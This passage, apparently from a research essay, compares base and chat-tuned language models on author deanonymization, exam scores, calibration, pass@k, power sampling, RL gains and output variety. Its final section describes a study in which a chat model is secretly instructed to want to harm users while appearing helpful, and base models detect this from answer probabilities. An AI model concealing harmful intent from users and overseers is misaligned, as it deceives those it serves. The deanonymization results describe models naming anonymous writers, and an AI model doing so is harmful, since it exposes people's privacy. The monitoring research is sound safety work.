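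Success could also be erratic. Stevens (2026) reported in *Claude knows who you are* that Opus 4.7 could reliably name him, a minor blogger, from a new text about Brazilian jiu-jitsu. According to an update to the LessWrong version, his success rate had dropped from about 90% to 15% by the next day, and he could not explain why. Several readers failed to replicate the result. One of them worried that a thousand people might try this, ten might succeed, and only those ten would write about it.

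*Frontier models need only one text*, from November 2026, largely settles that worry. The researchers tested chat models on 15,136 anonymous reviews from the 2020 machine-learning conference ICML, whose text and authorship had never been public. The models had no list of candidates and no web access, unlike the agents in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, which could search the web for clues. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time, Opus 5.5 49%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 22%. Even with the full list of 3,342 reviewers, a random guess would be right only about 0.03% of the time.

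Mills was right that models identify well-known writers more easily. Fable 5.2 named 76% of the ICML reviewers it rated as most familiar and none of those it rated as completely unfamiliar. On new Reddit comments, its accuracy was 69% for users with more than 500 posts in the forum over the past year and 2% for users with none. But the ability extends well beyond celebrities, since many of these people are known only within a small field or forum.

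Both topic and style help a model identify who wrote a text. For 34 recent papers on language technology, Opus 5.5 named one of the authors 12% of the time when it saw only keywords and had to name two likely researchers. This rose to 53% when it saw the title and abstract, and to 76% when it saw the full text and was asked who wrote it. On a smaller set of private reviews, its accuracy fell from about 41% to 15% after another model paraphrased them to disguise their style.

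The study included no base models, so it can't show whether the base version of Fable 5.2 would do even better. It does show that a chat model's training can help. On Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as slightly familiar, more reasoning before the answer raised its accuracy from 8% to 38%. Models learn to reason at this length largely through post-training, and a base model predicting the next token after "comment by" can't reason before it names the author.

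Chat models still sometimes give no guess when they could make one. When the researchers ran Fable 5.2 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, it gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with only 14 through the API. Testing it only in Claude Code would have missed its guesses on about a quarter of the comments.

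## Base and chat-tuned models on the same tests

When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it published exam results for the model before and after RLHF, and the two versions scored almost the same. Researchers have since compared small open models more closely. They found that a base model can often solve a problem it usually gets wrong if it gets many tries and someone can recognise the right answer.

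### GPT-4 on 28 exams

An appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base and RLHF models on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, which range from school subjects to law-school admission and wine. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. The base model did better on 15 exams and the RLHF model on 13. Their scores differed a lot on some exams, including the five below. The AP exams are American school exams that can earn college credit, and the AMC exams are maths contests.

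| Exam | GPT-4 base | After RLHF | Change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% | −8 of 60 |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% | −4 of 45 |
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% | +8 of 60 |
| AMC 10 | 28.0% | 24.0% | −1 of 25 |
| AMC 12 | 20.0% | 32.0% | +3 of 25 |

As the last column shows, even the fall in microeconomics is only about two standard errors, and among 28 exams we would expect one or two gaps of that size by chance. The average difference of 0.3 points is more informative. Judging by the spread across exams, its margin of error is about 2.6 points either way, so RLHF hid very little on tests like these.

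The format was fair to the base model, because each prompt included worked examples with explanations. Such examples can greatly raise a base model's scores. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from Yandex, the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 38.1% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt after seeing one worked example, but its scores stayed close to zero without one.

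OpenAI also says that RLHF degrades exam performance "without active effort". The two models may therefore have tied partly because OpenAI worked to prevent a loss, and a cruder tuning process might have hidden more of the base model's ability.

This is direct evidence against the claim that GPT-4 base is drastically more powerful, at least on exams. We can infer little from it about the skills janus's circle cares about most. OpenAI left free-response questions out of the comparison because its way of collecting those answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions. It published no comparison on open-ended writing.

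gwern saw the calculus drop as a possible case of hidden ability. If the base model scores nine points higher, a prompt that pushes the RLHF model out of its usual chat style might win those points back. gwern expected the RLHF model to keep all the base model's abilities somewhere, since OpenAI seemed to mix ordinary text prediction into the tuning and large networks have room to learn a new task without forgetting old ones. gwern conceded that this was unproven. The mechanism is plausible, but four calculus questions are thin support for it, and the chemistry scores would equally suggest that the base model hides abilities which RLHF brings out.

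### Calibration and truthfulness

GPT-4 base has a clearer advantage in calibration. A model is well calibrated if answers to which it gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* measures this on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test spanning 57 subjects. The average gap between probability and accuracy was 0.7 percentage points for the base model and 7.4 after RLHF.

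The RLHF formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model gives two answers probabilities of 70% and 30%, and each is correct that often. If the reward model's scores multiply the odds of the first answer by eight, its probability rises to about 95%, although it is still correct only 70% of the time. The calibration result supports the claim that base models are better at particular things, and it concerns the model named in the claim. It also gives anyone who reads a model's probabilities, as janus did when testing author inference, a good reason to prefer the base version.

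On TruthfulQA, however, GPT-4 base did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the RLHF model did much better. This test measures truthfulness with questions that have tempting wrong answers drawn from popular sayings and misconceptions. A text predictor can be expected to repeat what people commonly say, so the low score doesn't prove that GPT-4 base lacked the facts. But a user who just asked questions would have got more true answers from the chat model.

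### Many attempts at the same problem

A single answer per question may undersell a model whose answers vary a lot. Researchers therefore also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. For independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, it is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that is right 1% of the time has a pass@256 of 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%, but on average fewer than three of the 256 attempts are right. A programmer can find the right ones by running tests on the code. Someone with a medical question has no such check, and the roughly 253 wrong answers may look just as good as the right ones. A person choosing branches in Loom does the checking themselves, which works for picking out a good sentence but much less well for checking a long calculation.

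*GPT-Fathom* (2023), a benchmark study, compared OpenAI's base model code-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, a descendant tuned on examples and with RLHF. The tuned model scored the same or slightly worse on most benchmarks, but better on coding. Tuning seemed to have enabled it to solve, on the first attempt, coding problems that the base model could solve within 100 attempts.

A base model can overtake its tuned version as k, the number of attempts per problem, grows. Suppose the base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while the tuned model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt, the tuned model scores 60% and the base model 1%. With 256 attempts, the tuned model still scores 60%, but the base model scores 92%.

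Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder form of this pattern. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems with checkable answers. The trained models led when given few attempts per problem, but the base models caught up and then passed them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

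The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so lucky guesses do not explain the result.

In a newer comparison, *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 120 problems from AIME, an American maths competition. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a single attempt from 10.3% to 19.8%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base and trained models solved nearly the same share, 61.6% and 61.4%.

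No published test of this kind includes GPT-4 base. Given the *GPT-Fathom* result, GPT-4 base could probably also solve more coding problems in 100 attempts than in one. How many more is unknown, as is whether the gain would be smaller for chat GPT-4. The other studies examine reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which differs from the RLHF in OpenAI's exam comparison.

### Power sampling

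It would be more useful to get the better answer out of a base model without having to recognise it. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposed a method for this, called power sampling. It is related to the best-of sampling that gwern had suggested to janus, but more careful. Power sampling favours complete answers that are probable under the base model, by replacing the probability p(x) of each answer x with one proportional to p(x)ᵅ. With α = 4, the value used in the experiments, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

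Users have long done something similar by lowering the temperature, a setting that makes software favour the likeliest token at each step. The two methods can disagree, as Karan and Du show with a language of two tokens, a and b, and texts of length two. Their probabilities are 0 for aa, 0.40 for ab, and 0.25 each for ba and bb. (These sum to 0.9, a slip that does not affect the comparison.) Take α = 2 and compare the weights of the two possible first tokens:

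| First token | Low temperature | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|
| a | (0 + 0.40)² = 0.160 | 0² + 0.40² = 0.160 |
| b | (0.25 + 0.25)² = 0.250 | 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 |

Low-temperature sampling is more likely to pick b because the probabilities of its two fairly likely continuations add up, while power sampling is more likely to pick a because it leads to the single most probable text. In a maths problem, b might be a common first step that doesn't lead towards any particular solution, and a might be a rarer step that leads to a clean one.

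The method approximates the new probabilities because no one can calculate them for every possible text. The software generates a block of 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far, and has the model rewrite everything after it. The software keeps the rewrite if it is more probable under the sharpened distribution, after correcting for how readily the model proposes each version. Otherwise it keeps the rewrite only some of the time. It repeats this ten times for each block before generating the next.

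Karan and Du used MATH500 (competition maths problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks) to compare the method with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used only maths problems. All scores are for a single final answer.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
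| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

These gains are striking for a method with no training, but low temperature alone accounts for much of them. On MATH500, it produced 19.4 points of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 25.2-point gain. The most lopsided row, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct on HumanEval, is the least informative, because Phi is not a base model and reinforcement learning made it worse at programming.

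Karan and Du estimate that power sampling generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) cut the running time by up to a factor of 12.6 by concentrating the rewrites where the model is uncertain. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved on the same three small models.

The method did much worse in tests by Zhang and colleagues. Across three base models, it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH500. Their baseline of ordinary sampling already used a fairly low temperature, which explains part of the difference. On the harder AIME problems, the method brought no consistent gain. The 4-billion-parameter model failed to give a final answer 22.4% of the time, up from 12.2%, and fell into repetition about twice as often. Repetitive text can be highly probable, so a method that favors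 probable text may well produce it.

Power sampling therefore supports the modest claim that ordinary tests miss some of what a base model can do. It is unknown whether it would help GPT-4 base. The models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, and a larger model might have more ability that ordinary tests miss, or it might already give its best answer more often.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

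Some results suggest that reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, in which case the base model sets the upper limit on what its chat version can do. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 school maths problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The study found that short training mostly taught the model to format its answers properly, although much longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

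The changes can also be small. Zhang and colleagues had their base model write an answer but replaced its top-choice token with the trained model's wherever the two differed. These replacements made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, was enough alone to recover 35%.

The base model may not already have been able to reason as well as the trained model, because the trained model had to supply the right token at the right place. Simple rules could not replace it. Inserting "Wait", a word the trained model often uses before checking its work, at points fixed by a rule cut accuracy by more than half.

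The best evidence that reinforcement learning can add an ability comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025). The study used a family of programming puzzles on which the starting model solved none of the 100 test problems, even with 128 attempts at each. Those 12,800 or more failures suggest an average success rate below about 0.02%. After reinforcement learning in stages, the model solved every problem. Even if the starting model had some tiny chance of producing the solutions, it was too small to matter to a user. The starting model had already gone through post-training, so the result does not compare a raw base model with its tuned version. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) did start from a raw model, a checkpoint from the text-prediction stage, and reports that reinforcement learning raised its success rate both for one attempt and for 32.

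The results may conflict because the models were trained differently. Reinforcement learning rewards correct attempts, so a problem that the model never solves gives it nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about standard training. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and training samples eight, the chance of seeing a success is less than 1%. Training that starts with easier problems can get around this.

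*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested reinforcement learning in a controlled setting. It found real gains at 128 attempts only when pre-training had covered little of the task and the reinforcement learning problems were at the edge of the model's ability. Ordinary maths tests often don't meet the first condition, and gains on them can be small. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) found that three models trained with reinforcement learning solved fewer than 10% of the problems their starting model had failed, even with 1,024 attempts.

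So a chat model can exceed the abilities of the base model it was made from. That matters more for current chat models than for the GPT-4 of 2023, whose exam scores barely changed with RLHF. The meaning of "base" has also changed. Yandex's 2026 model went through a dedicated stage of training on reasoning and tool use before its developers released it as a base model. Results from models trained this way are a poor guide to GPT-4 base.

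### Variety and mode collapse

Users of base models complain most about the sameness of chat models' writing. In *Generative AI mode collapse*, gwern blames preference tuning such as RLHF, and says the sameness persists because each answer, read alone, looks better than before tuning. Readers notice it only across many outputs, for instance when a model keeps steering poems towards rhyme. gwern adds that raising the temperature no longer helps much, because the tuned model gives nearly the same answers at every setting.

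The essay offers examples and argument but no measurements. Zhang and colleagues did measure variety, though in maths answers. For each AIME problem, they collected 16 answers from each model and compared the first 300 characters to count distinct openings. The base model averaged 15.6 distinct openings and the trained model 3.2. The number of distinct final answers fell much less, from 9.4 to 8.0.

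The narrowing was also partly avoidable. The hybrid that took 4% of its tokens from the trained model kept 9.7 distinct openings and nearly all of the accuracy. At 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, clearly more than the trained model did.

GPT-4 base's output was probably more varied than chat GPT-4's, but these figures can't be used to estimate by how much, since they come from a small model, a different kind of tuning and a task with one right answer. They also don't measure creativity, since sixteen different openings to a story could all be dull.

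GPT-4 base may have been more varied than today's base models because its training data mostly predates ChatGPT. gwern points out that text written by ChatGPT has since spread across the web and into training data, so even untuned models now imitate its style.

### Detecting hidden intentions

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) reports a result in favour of base models that concerns a signal human readers cannot see. In a hidden instruction, Amram told a 7-billion-parameter chat model, Olmo 3 Instruct, that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity here, and that it should act helpful, harmless and honest. The model then answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do after getting too much change from a cashier. Amram removed any answer that contained telltale words or looked suspicious to another copy of the model. The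 remaining answers read like ordinary advice.

Amram then showed each answer to the base version of Olmo under two different headings. One described an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user, the other an ordinary assistant. The evidence from an answer x is

log P(x | harmful heading) − log P(x | ordinary heading)

Summed over 30 answers, this score separated the secretly harmful model from an uninstructed one with an AUC of 0.94. That means the harmful model's answers would score higher than the uninstructed model's 94% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When Amram instead showed chat models both instructions and asked which assistant had written the answers, GPT-4.1 got 0.48 and Olmo Instruct 0.36. With a single answer, the base model's AUC was only 0.62.

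The comparison favours the base model less than it seems to. When Amram read the probabilities that Olmo Instruct itself gave to the answers under the real instructions, ten answers were enough to separate the two sets perfectly. The chat model had the information, but asking it a question did not bring it out. Much of the gap therefore comes from using the models in different ways, as it did when models inferred authors' traits from dating profiles.

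There is some evidence that base models have a real advantage when judging answers from another company's model. On the same Olmo answers, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 0.82, while its chat version scored 0.61 even with the exact instructions. Amram suggests that base models resemble one another because they learn from similar text, whereas each company's post-training changes its chat model in a different way. The advantage did not appear in a harder test on Qwen's answers, where the base and chat versions of Olmo were about equally bad at telling a secret wish to harm from a secret wish for friendship.

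The method also requires a good guess about what to look for. A heading that mentioned a hidden intention without specifying it flagged a model that Amram had openly told to love owls as readily as a model with a secret. That heading therefore mostly detected that the model had received an instruction. Amram also put the intentions into the models' instructions, and an intention built in by training might leave different traces.

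GPT-4 base could in principle do the same job, because the method needs only the probabilities that a model assigns to a text. Its good calibration and skill at picking up clues about authors are reasons to expect it to do well. But a good score wouldn't show that post-training had hidden this ability unless chat GPT-4 was given the same test, with its probabilities read in the same way.
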